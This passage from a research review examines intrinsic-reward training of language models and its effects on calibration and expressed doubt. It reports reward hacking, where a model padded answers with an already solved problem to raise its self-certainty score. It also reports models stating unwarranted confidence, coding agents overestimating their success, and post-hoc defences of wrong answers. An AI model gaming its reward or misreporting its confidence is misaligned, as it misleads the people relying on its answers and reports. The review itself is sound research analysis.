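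One of the paper's own samples shows that a model can sound sure of code that doesn't work. At step 50, the model planned a program to count types of terrain on a map, wrote it, explained each function, and ended with, "This code should correctly solve the problem and provide the desired output." As printed, the program would crash at the first region of the map, because one function expects a list of regions and another passes it a single region. Small models often write broken code, and the paper uses the sample to illustrate the growth of explanations, not their accuracy. Still, nothing in the explanation tells a reader that the code might be wrong.

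### A fixed scorer and a changing one

In Intuitor, the model being trained computes its own reward, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a fixed scorer, a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the 100th update, the model trained with the fixed scorer learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Self-certainty is averaged over the whole output, so the predictable text of the solved problem raised the score without improving the answer to the question. The model's outputs became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training with the changing scorer stayed stable.

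Zhao et al.'s experiment supports the claim that a fixed scorer is easy to exploit, but not their broader conclusion that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation. A changing scorer doesn't remove the incentive, since a model that has learned to append solved problems will also predict them confidently. Even before training, the 7B model would solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one. With the original settings, this became more common as training continued, even though the scorer was changing. The researchers stopped it with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more attempts per problem.

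The stability of training also depends on how the score is used to update the model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model by following the derivative of self-certainty, as the proof in *No Free Lunch* assumes, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intuitor's usual method, which only weights whole attempts by their relative scores, was more stable.

### Confidence in the answer alone

Padding can't raise the average if the reward ignores everything except the answer. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, take this approach in the method called RLSF. A frozen model writes ten solutions to each question, each starting with a different token. The program finds the answer in each solution and scores it by

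$$c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(p_i^{(1)}-p_i^{(2)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the two highest token probabilities at position $i$. The researchers rank the solutions by this score and train a reward model to reproduce the ranking. They then train the original model in one of two ways: by reinforcement learning against the reward model (PPO), or directly on the ranked pairs (DPO).

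The rankings do carry information about quality. On pairs of mathematics solutions, the reward models chose the one people preferred 76% and 81% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model trained on human preferences scored 97%.

Van Niekerk et al. also claim that RLSF improves calibration on every task they examined. They measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Lower is better, and all figures are percentages.

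| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after PPO | Calibration error, before → after PPO | Calibration error after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 → 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 → 19.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 → 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 → 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 → 7.8 | 10.5 |
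| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 → 12.5 | 17.4 |

PPO reduced the error in four of the six cases and slightly increased it in two. DPO increased it in five. The claim therefore holds only partly for PPO and does not hold for DPO.

On ARC Easy, which showed the largest improvement, most of the original 16.1 points of calibration error must have come from underconfidence. With 97% of answers right, overconfidence can account for at most three points, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Rewarding confidence is an obvious remedy for underconfidence, so this improvement isn't a cure for overconfidence either.

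The evidence is weaker where models were often wrong. Phi-2's calibration error fell by 5.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.7, roughly what would happen if it stayed equally confident and got more answers right. On GSM8K, Qwen's calibration error after PPO was 41.9. A model with the same accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have had an error of 41.4, so Qwen's confidence was no better calibrated than complete certainty.

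One example does show overconfidence falling. A question from CommonsenseQA asks what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject. The model chose "fatigue" instead of "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for "fatigue" dropped from 99.3% to 71.2%. Its explanation after training was that the ultimate goal is knowledge but the immediate effect could be tiredness. Van Niekerk and colleagues regard this as a better explanation. It is also a more persuasive defence of a wrong answer, written after the answer, and it gives no sign that the model now assigned about 29% probability to other answers. The researchers note elsewhere that the trained model sometimes justifies its answers post hoc.

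### What has to remain true during training

Yang and colleagues give two conditions for a reward based on low entropy to be informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful share of the probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the training questions. Zhao and colleagues saw the first condition fail with Llama3.2-3B-Base, whose near-zero accuracy on MATH didn't improve.

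Both conditions can hold at the start and still not be enough. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove this with a deliberately simple model whose first token commits it to one of three paths:

| Path | Initial probability | Certainty level |
|---|---|---|
| Common error | 80% | 0 |
| Correct answer | 19% | 1 |
| Rare error | 1% | 2 |

The correct path is more certain than the error the model usually makes, so confidence and correctness are positively correlated. But the rare error is more certain still. Training on self-certainty multiplies the odds of each path by $e^{\theta}$ for every step up in certainty, where $\theta$ grows as training continues. The probability of the correct path is then

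$$p_\theta(\text{correct})=\frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80+0.19\,e^{\theta}+0.01\,e^{2\theta}},\qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\,p_\theta(\text{correct})=p_\theta(\text{correct})\,\big(1-\mu(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mu(\theta)$ is the current average certainty level. The derivative equals the covariance between certainty and correctness. Accuracy therefore improves for exactly as long as the model's more certain outputs are more often right. It rises from 19% to about 52%, at which point the common and the rare error are equally likely. After that, most of the remaining competition comes from the more certain error, and accuracy falls towards zero while average self-certainty keeps rising.

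The proof leaves out the drift penalty and treats a language model as a choice among three paths, so it can't predict when a real model will start to get worse. But it does show that the defence of confidence requires confidence to track correctness on the training questions and to continue doing so as training changes the model. A high correlation before training, or success at picking the best of many answers from a fixed model, establishes only the first of these conditions.

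The evidence for the second part is mixed. After Intuitor training, correct answers to MATH500 had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and the separation was clearer than after training with the answer key. But when Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 while its accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

By the end of that kind of training, a model can still say it is checking its work but fail to correct a mistake. One problem required the proper divisors of 284. The model wrote "Let me confirm" and listed 2 × 142 = 284, then left 142 out of the divisors. An earlier version of the same model had solved the problem with lower self-certainty.

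### Keeping the gains from fading

Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging self-certainty over a whole response obscures important differences between tokens, so they ranked each response's tokens by self-certainty. Rewarding only the most certain tenth brought fast early gains and a large later decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains.

Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, therefore compares responses in ten 100-token windows along the ranking. A response beats another if its tokens are more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. With eight responses, a response must beat at least six of the seven others, and at most two can do so. The method excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the remaining responses earn the same reward.

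In tests on 12 benchmarks, the final version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with the method averaged 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor's best version and 36.1% for training with an answer key. The method also beat both Intuitor and the answer key on Qwen3-1.7B, but on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the answer key did better, 27.6% to 26.2%. In one comparison, the method's accuracy ended 0.7 points below its peak, while Intuitor's ended 7.0 points below. When training simply rewarded the two responses with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy fell from a peak of 75.9% to 6.1% by the end.

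Selective Internal Feedback can preserve accuracy for longer, at least in models of up to three billion parameters. The reason is unclear, and the voting rule itself doesn't prevent padding. If a model added a long passage of highly predictable text to a response, the padded version would beat the original in nine of the ten windows, because every window except the last would then cover more certain tokens. The method also still rewards only certainty. Its comparison includes the least certain parts of a response, where hesitation is likely to show, so better accuracy doesn't resolve the worry that training could discourage models from expressing doubt.

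### Intrinsic rewards that do not pay for certainty

The selection argument applies to rewards for being certain now or for agreeing with other attempts. Some rewards that researchers call intrinsic are for neither of these, though the labels can be confusing. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) groups confidence, entropy and information gain together and connects Intuitor with curiosity. But Intuitor's only reward is for self-certainty, so it doesn't reward exploring the unfamiliar.

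*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a curiosity reward. It includes an exploration reward that is high when the model's attempts disagree:

$$r_j=\tanh(-\log w_j),\qquad w_j\propto f_j^{\,2},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of attempts that give answer $j$. If the attempts split evenly between two answers, the reward for either is 0.60. If 90% of them give one answer, the reward for that answer is only about 0.01. This part of the reward works against settling on a consensus, so the argument about premature commitment doesn't apply to it. It doesn't consult the truth either, and a model could earn it by remaining undecided about a question it could solve.

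Other systems use a model's uncertainty to choose its training problems. In R-Zero, as He and colleagues describe it, one model poses problems and gets the highest reward when a second model, the solver, is about 50% confident. This reward doesn't encourage the posing model to make the solver sound sure. But the solver learns from majority votes, so the selection argument applies fully to it. It may even apply more strongly, because if the solver's confidence were well calibrated, its most common answer would be wrong on about half of these problems.

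Information gain on later text is different again. In a method called RLP, the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an existing document, and the reward measures how much the chain helped. One can write this as

$$r(c)=\log p(x\mid \text{context},c)-\log p(x\mid \text{context}),$$

where $c$ is the chain of thought and $x$ is the token that actually comes next. If the chain raises the probability of that token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it makes the model confident of some other token, so that the probability of the right one falls to 0.05, the reward is −1.39. Misplaced certainty therefore costs the model something. He and colleagues classify the reward as external for this reason: the document supplies an answer that the model didn't choose. "Information gain" can also mean a fall in the model's own uncertainty, with no such check, and a reward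 for that would be a certainty reward under another name.

RLP also weakens the argument from scarcity. Ordinary documents supply the next words for the model to predict, so a developer without an answer key doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. But RLP's reward favours predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, and a chain of thought can improve a prediction without faithfully describing how the model made it.

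## The argument that outside rewards produce the same overconfidence

On a third view of the debate, whether a reward penalizes unwarranted confidence matters more than whether it comes from inside or outside the model. RLP penalizes such confidence but an ordinary answer key does not, so on this view a model trained on an answer key should become overconfident too.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

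Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. It can give its best guess and claim to be 99% sure, give the same guess and say it is 20% sure, or say it doesn't know. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, both guesses earn 0.2 on average and saying it doesn't know earns nothing. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this reward as indifferent to the model's confidence.

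The reward favours guessing over abstaining, and *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that it can encourage overconfident guesses. Consistent with this, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models with stronger training of this kind attempted far more questions in a factual test.

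### Why confidence rises anyway

Indifference alone would leave a model's confidence where it was. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a proof that training on correctness concentrates probability. The expected reward on a question $x$ is the total probability of the correct outputs, $\mathcal Y^+$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y^+}\pi(y\mid x).$$

The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. The possible distributions form a simplex, a shape whose corners each put all the probability on a single output, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. Ma and colleagues conclude that any optimal model gives one correct output a probability of 1.

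That conclusion is too strong. If three outputs are correct, a model that gives each of them a third of the probability also earns the full reward. According to the paper's own appendix, any distribution over correct outputs is optimal, so the reward allows a model to concentrate on one correct output but doesn't require it to. Ma et al. trained without a drift penalty, but with one, the best model would keep the correct outputs in their original proportions, for the same reason as under majority voting.

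A model that is certain of a correct answer is perfectly calibrated, so the overconfidence has to arise on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities change gradually as a question changes, so its near-certainty carries over to similar questions, even though changing one number can make the old answer wrong. This argument is plausible but informal, and it doesn't show how far the certainty spreads.

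Another formula in the paper gives a more useful account, although Ma et al. derive it to explain why rewards for calibration can interfere with accuracy. Let $R$ be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence an output states, and let $p$ be the model's accuracy on the question. Under an idealized update that rewards correctness (the natural policy gradient), average confidence changes in proportion to

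$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)=p(1-p)\big(\bar\phi_{\text{right}}-\bar\phi_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidence of right and wrong outputs. If right attempts usually sound surer, rewarding them also makes sure-sounding language more common.

However, accuracy rises faster, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and its stated confidence is 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its stated confidence then rises a tenth as fast as its accuracy, so the gap between them narrows. Overconfidence grows only where the more confident language spreads to questions the model has not become better at answering.

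The update rule can also cause overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a very simple model to predict the probabilities of random events. With GRPO, the model came to predict the highest available probability for events with a true probability above 50% and the lowest for those below. It stayed calibrated with PPO, RLOO, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

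Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the reward is the negative of the squared error. At a prediction of 70%, training pushes the prediction up a little each time the event happens and down more strongly each time it doesn't, and the pushes balance on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes about equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the prediction keeps rising. A penalty for overconfidence can therefore fail because of how the training program processes it.

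### Calibration before and after training on an answer key

Ma et al. trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems with an answer key. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks before and after training. Accuracy is a percentage, and the two error measures range from 0 to 1.

| Confidence taken from | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
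|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

After training, calibration error was lower on both measures of confidence. The paper bases its claim that training worsened calibration on the overconfidence error for token probabilities, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. By the paper's formula, the overconfidence error can't exceed the overall error, yet the reported values after training are 0.362 for overconfidence and 0.248 overall. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident groups, in which case training reduced the total error but made the remaining overconfidence more severe.

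A second figure is hard to reconcile with the table. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Ma and colleagues report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The trained model solved at most 42.5% of these problems, so its calibration error should have been at least 0.55, but the table gives 0.370 for token probabilities and 0.515 for stated confidence.

Nearly all of the error in stated confidence was overconfidence, which implies that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95% while accuracy rose by 11 points. That matches the covariance account, in which confidence rises but accuracy rises faster. The fall in AUROC to 0.532 is more serious, because it means the stated percentage was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer would have learned almost nothing from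 it.

Calibration error also fell in nine of ten comparisons on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and on two of three programming benchmarks. The evidence supports a weaker version of the third view, which is that training on an answer key usually reduces average calibration error because accuracy improves, but leaves models heavily overconfident on hard problems.

### How overconfident current models are

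*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Most stated one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

Agents that carry out longer tasks show the same problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed change and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its changes worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% and 22% of its changes worked, while Claude Opus 4.5's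 averaged 61% and 27% worked. The estimates hardly separated success from failure, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance level.

Seeing a plausible solution may itself have raised the agents' confidence. One task involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before seeing a solution, an agent that could read the existing code put the chance of success at 45%, because the change depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. Another agent read the finished change, found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the change failed.

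These agents could also express doubt that was no better than overconfidence as a report of uncertainty. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates during its work, the average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The fall was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (April 2026) reported a similar result for an agent that estimated how often a repeated analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. The agent's estimates clustered between 30 and 70 out of 100 and were only weakly related to what happened.

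*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on shopping, household and website tasks. The model's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is the most recent comparison of models from different developers. In July 2026, Lee showed six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. Random matching would be right a third of the time. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the condition with no background information, and the correlations pool four versions of the task.

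| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Three models were more confident when they were wrong. But two of the six weren't overconfident on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was far too low. The texts were also unusual, because the youngest author wrote the most formal answer. A misleading cue like that can make a model both confident and wrong, so these numbers don't indicate how models behave on ordinary questions.

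A more conventional test also found underconfidence. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) put 172 specialist examination questions to several models in Spanish and English. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities for its answers were slightly too low, with calibration errors of 0.049 and 0.062. A doctor who accepted only answers with a probability of at least 90% would have rejected 37 answers in Spanish, only three of them wrong, and 45 in English, only four of them wrong. Gemma 4 12B was overconfident, since its answers above the same threshold were right about 85% of the time.

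Current models therefore differ considerably, and not all are severely overconfident. We can't tell from these tests whether training with answer keys causes the overconfidence, because developers combine several kinds of training. Finding out requires comparing models before and after training, as Ma and colleagues did.

### Which confidence an intrinsic reward would use

Most of these measurements concern percentages that models state, whereas intrinsic rewards use token probabilities or agreement among attempts. If an output includes a stated percentage, its self-certainty score depends only on how predictable the digits are, not on what they mean. A model could raise its score a little by writing "95%" every time.

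A certainty reward can still work when token probabilities are overconfident. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so raising every attempt's self-certainty by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. For the reward to work, right attempts need to score higher than wrong attempts at the same question.

By that standard, training on an answer key can make token confidence more useful. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. They measured confidence from the most probable tokens at each position, much as self-certainty does, and averaged it over each chain of thought. They then took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of the chains. Before training, this vote scored 46.4% and an ordinary majority vote scored 46.2%. After training, the two votes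 scored 62.8% and 57.4%.

More than half of the improvement came from a single benchmark, AIME 2025, and choosing only the most confident chain did slightly worse than the ordinary vote. Before it started reasoning, the trained model also tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Its confidence at that point predicted success with an AUROC of 0.320, down from 0.594. Li et al. found that confidence became informative only once the model had committed to an approach.

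The confidence a model expresses to readers can therefore be badly calibrated even when its token probabilities are still a workable training signal. Rewarding it for certainty also wouldn't be safe just because the percentages it states are well calibrated.

### What an answer key still corrects

Defenders of answer keys can reply that a reward that does not depend on confidence is better than one that rises with it. In the earlier example of four attempts, the self-certainty reward reinforced a confident wrong attempt most strongly, while the answer key made that attempt less likely. This difference accumulates over many updates on the same question.

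An answer key is least effective at correcting a model's most confident errors. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail, and a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer will usually repeat it every time. If the right answer has a probability of 5%, eight attempts will include it only 34% of the time. At 1%, the figure is 8%. A certainty reward does worse even on these questions, because it still ranks the wrong attempts and reinforces the most confident ones. Majority voting, like an answer key, gives no signal when all the attempts agree.

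Training meant to make wrong attempts less likely doesn't guarantee that the model becomes less sure of its errors. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on tokens without a positive advantage. This should have lowered the probability of the responses the model had sampled, but the average probability of right and wrong responses rose.

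An outside reward that penalizes one wrong answer could make a model more confident in another. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second is correct. If training eliminates the third answer and the other two keep their proportions, the probability of the first rises to 0.78. With repeated training, the model would eventually sample the first answer and be penalized for it too, but only on questions in the training set.

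### Comparing the two kinds of training

A fair comparison would train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward, and then measure their calibration. Zhao and colleagues came close when they found that self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after training on an answer key. But they tested discrimination rather than calibration, and a model can discriminate well while being overconfident on every answer.

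Comparing results from separate papers is unreliable. Ma and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.534 for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on AIME 2024 before any training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, measured 0.753 for a model of the same name on the same benchmark. This difference in starting points is larger than most of the effects that a comparison would be meant to detect.

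*TTCL* still offers a useful test of the third view, because its rewards are intrinsic but penalize unwarranted confidence. It rewards the model for giving the majority answer and, separately, for stating a confidence close to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B's calibration error on AIME 2024 fell from 0.753 to 0.120, and its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.8%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its calibration error fell from 0.906 to 0.352, although it still answered only 3.5% correctly.

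In one experiment, the method also improved on calibration learned from an answer key. A version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems with known answers had an error of 0.730 on a set of factual questions. Further training with *TTCL* on those questions, but not their answers, lowered the error to 0.290. The comparison was uneven because only the second stage used factual questions, but it shows that an intrinsic reward can reduce overconfidence when overstating confidence is penalized.

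The penalty for overconfidence depends on the attempts disagreeing. As *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out, a reward based entirely on a model's own outputs reinforces any error that its attempts share. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, *TTCL* gives the highest reward for stating 100% confidence. Majority voting also makes such agreement more common, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues warn that the two rewards could reinforce each other until the model gives one wrong answer with a confidence near 1. To slow this down, they take the targets from earlier rounds of training instead of the current attempts. An answer key doesn't create this loop, because it marks a wrong answer as wrong however often the model repeats it.

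## Does training on confidence remove expressed doubt?

If rewards for certainty suppress doubt, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" should become rarer during training. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 MATH problems with a certainty reward and no answer key. The models made eight attempts at each problem, and each update used 128 problems. For the runs that used self-certainty, the researchers counted how often 14 "transitional words" appeared in the models' answers to MATH500. They don't define the frequency they report, but the values look like shares of all words, so 0.054 would mean 54 words in every thousand.

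| Model | Word frequency at steps 0 → 20 → 80 | MATH500 accuracy (%) at steps 0 → 20 → 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.054 → 0.044 → 0.034 | 58.7 → 62.1 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053 → 0.044 → 0.044 | 59.1 → 57.1 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 → 0.004 → 0.003 | 52.4 → 58.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.005 → 0.003 → 0.002 | 63.6 → 62.1 → 49.6 |

All four models used fewer words expressing doubt as training went on. Qwen3-1.7B's use of them fell by more than a third and was still falling at the end. Qwen3-4B's use fell by about a sixth, nearly all in the first 20 steps, and then levelled off. Use fell by more than half in the two Qwen2.5 models, but they had used few of these words to begin with.

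### Underconfidence first, overconfidence later

Zhang and colleagues explain the results in two stages. At first the model is underconfident. It keeps reconsidering and often fails to finish, so using fewer transitional words helps. As training continues, these words become too rare, and the model settles on its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

One of their examples is the polynomial problem from earlier, in which a model trained on token-level entropy added up its terms incorrectly. Before training, the model found the right remainder, −13x + 3. It then considered writing it as 3 − 13x, checked the sign, returned to the question of format and ran out of space before giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training, it solved the problem directly, and at step 80 it made the addition mistake.

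The researchers also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format, a box around the final answer. These counts come from training on self-certainty:

| Step | Right and in the box | Right but not in the box | Wrong | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 | 261 |

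The last total differs from the paper's, which is 235 right answers and 261 wrong ones at step 40. The paper repeats the 235 in its text, but its own counts by category add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, and 261 right answers also fits the 52.6% accuracy it reports for that step. The model therefore lost 28 right answers between steps 20 and 40, about half the loss the paper describes, and its accuracy continued to fall after step 40. The rows add up to 496, 495 and 496, although MATH500 has 500 problems.

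The corrected counts support the first stage of the explanation. In the first 20 steps, the model didn't find more right answers, but it learned to put almost all the ones it found in the box. But much of this underconfidence may depend on the test, because Zhang and colleagues limited MATH500 answers to 3,072 tokens. A model that keeps checking a correct answer loses credit under that limit but might get it under a longer one. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, self-certainty training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 26.9% to 34.6% at step 40, but the score fell to 19.2% at step 60. Each problem is worth nearly four percentage points, so the gain was about two problems.

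The researchers also averaged the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version, which has lower entropy, and trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Mixtures with at most 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved considerably, but those with 20% improved little or not at all. This further supports the idea that such training helps only models that start out too uncertain.

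The second stage is harder to defend. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by almost five points between steps 20 and 80, but it used transitional words equally often at both steps, so a continuing loss of these words can't explain the decline. The example of overconfidence also comes from a training run that was still doing well, with the model solving 70.2% of MATH500 problems at step 80, compared with 58.7% before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had been trained on far more mathematics, improved from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its knowledge allows it to reason well with fewer transitional words, but they report no word counts for it.

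### Certainty rewards on programming problems

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. Two of the five researchers had helped develop Intuitor. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on 6,753 programming problems. Four runs each used a different certainty reward, and a fifth rewarded programs that passed test cases.

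| Measure | Step 10 | Step 100, certainty rewards | Step 100, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy of the output | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Training with test cases also shortened the outputs, but it preserved most of the entropy and the reasoning words. The model and the problems were the same, so the comparison is fairly direct, and it supports the view that certainty rewards remove deliberation that an external reward leaves in place. Intuitor produced longer solutions on a different model, but this result shows that the effect doesn't generalize to every model and task.

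The figures for reasoning words are hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues don't list the words, and they call the measure a "density" in one passage and a count in others. If it is a density, the words became less than half as common in the text. If it is a count per response, they became more common, rising from about 1.7 per thousand tokens to between 4 and 7, because the responses shrank faster than the number of reasoning words in them.

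The outputs didn't always get shorter, either. In a further set of experiments, three of the four certainty rewards produced outputs close to the limit of 8,192 tokens with entropy near zero, so a long chain of thought can evidently be as certain as a short one. These runs had the same listed settings as the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why the results differ. The same three rewards led to short outputs with 8 or 12 attempts per problem instead of 16.

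Training on self-certainty raised this model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench to about 15% around step 50, but accuracy had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. A small drift penalty slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Training on test cases could repair some of the damage if it began early enough. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 steps with test cases, the model scored 15.1%, close to the 15.4% it reached with test cases alone. When the switch came after 105 steps, the model scored only 12.0%, whereas a model trained on token-level entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%.

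A larger model didn't get worse in the same way. Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench after training on self-certainty and 34.6% after training with test cases. On a newer version, the two scores were almost equal. Yet Jin and colleagues report that reasoning words became less frequent under every certainty reward at all the model sizes they tried. A model can therefore use fewer of these words while becoming more accurate, and good benchmark results don't show that it still expresses doubt when it should.

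### Different rewards fail in different ways

Majority voting follows a similar course, although it doesn't reward certainty in the text. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model matched or exceeded the same model trained with an answer key. Later, its attempts agreed with one another more and more often while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every combination eventually failed. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

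The five rewards affected the text differently:

- Self-certainty and majority voting caused a gradual decline, with no collapse during the first pass through the data.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers very short.
- Token-level and trajectory-level entropy led to repetition.

He et al. didn't count expressions of doubt, but these patterns would affect such a count. Very short answers omit doubt along with everything else, and repetitive answers could contain "let me check" many times without any checking. The rankings of the rewards also differ between studies. Self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail in He et al.'s experiments, but it caused the largest loss of accuracy in Jin et al.'s main experiment.

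He and colleagues also question the explanation based on transitional words. They found that base models from two families collapsed sooner under intrinsic rewards than models with further training, even though base models start with higher entropy. If high entropy helped reasoning, they argue, the base models should have done better. This is good evidence that a model's initial entropy doesn't predict how well training will go. But the models compared differ in many other ways, so removing doubt could still harm a particular model.

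DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose outputs collapsed in the programming experiments, was one of the more stable models in that comparison. When it was trained on mathematics with majority voting, more than 80% of its rewards remained correct throughout. The outcomes must have differed because of the reward, the subject or both.

He and colleagues trained 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each on a single problem, rewarding low trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

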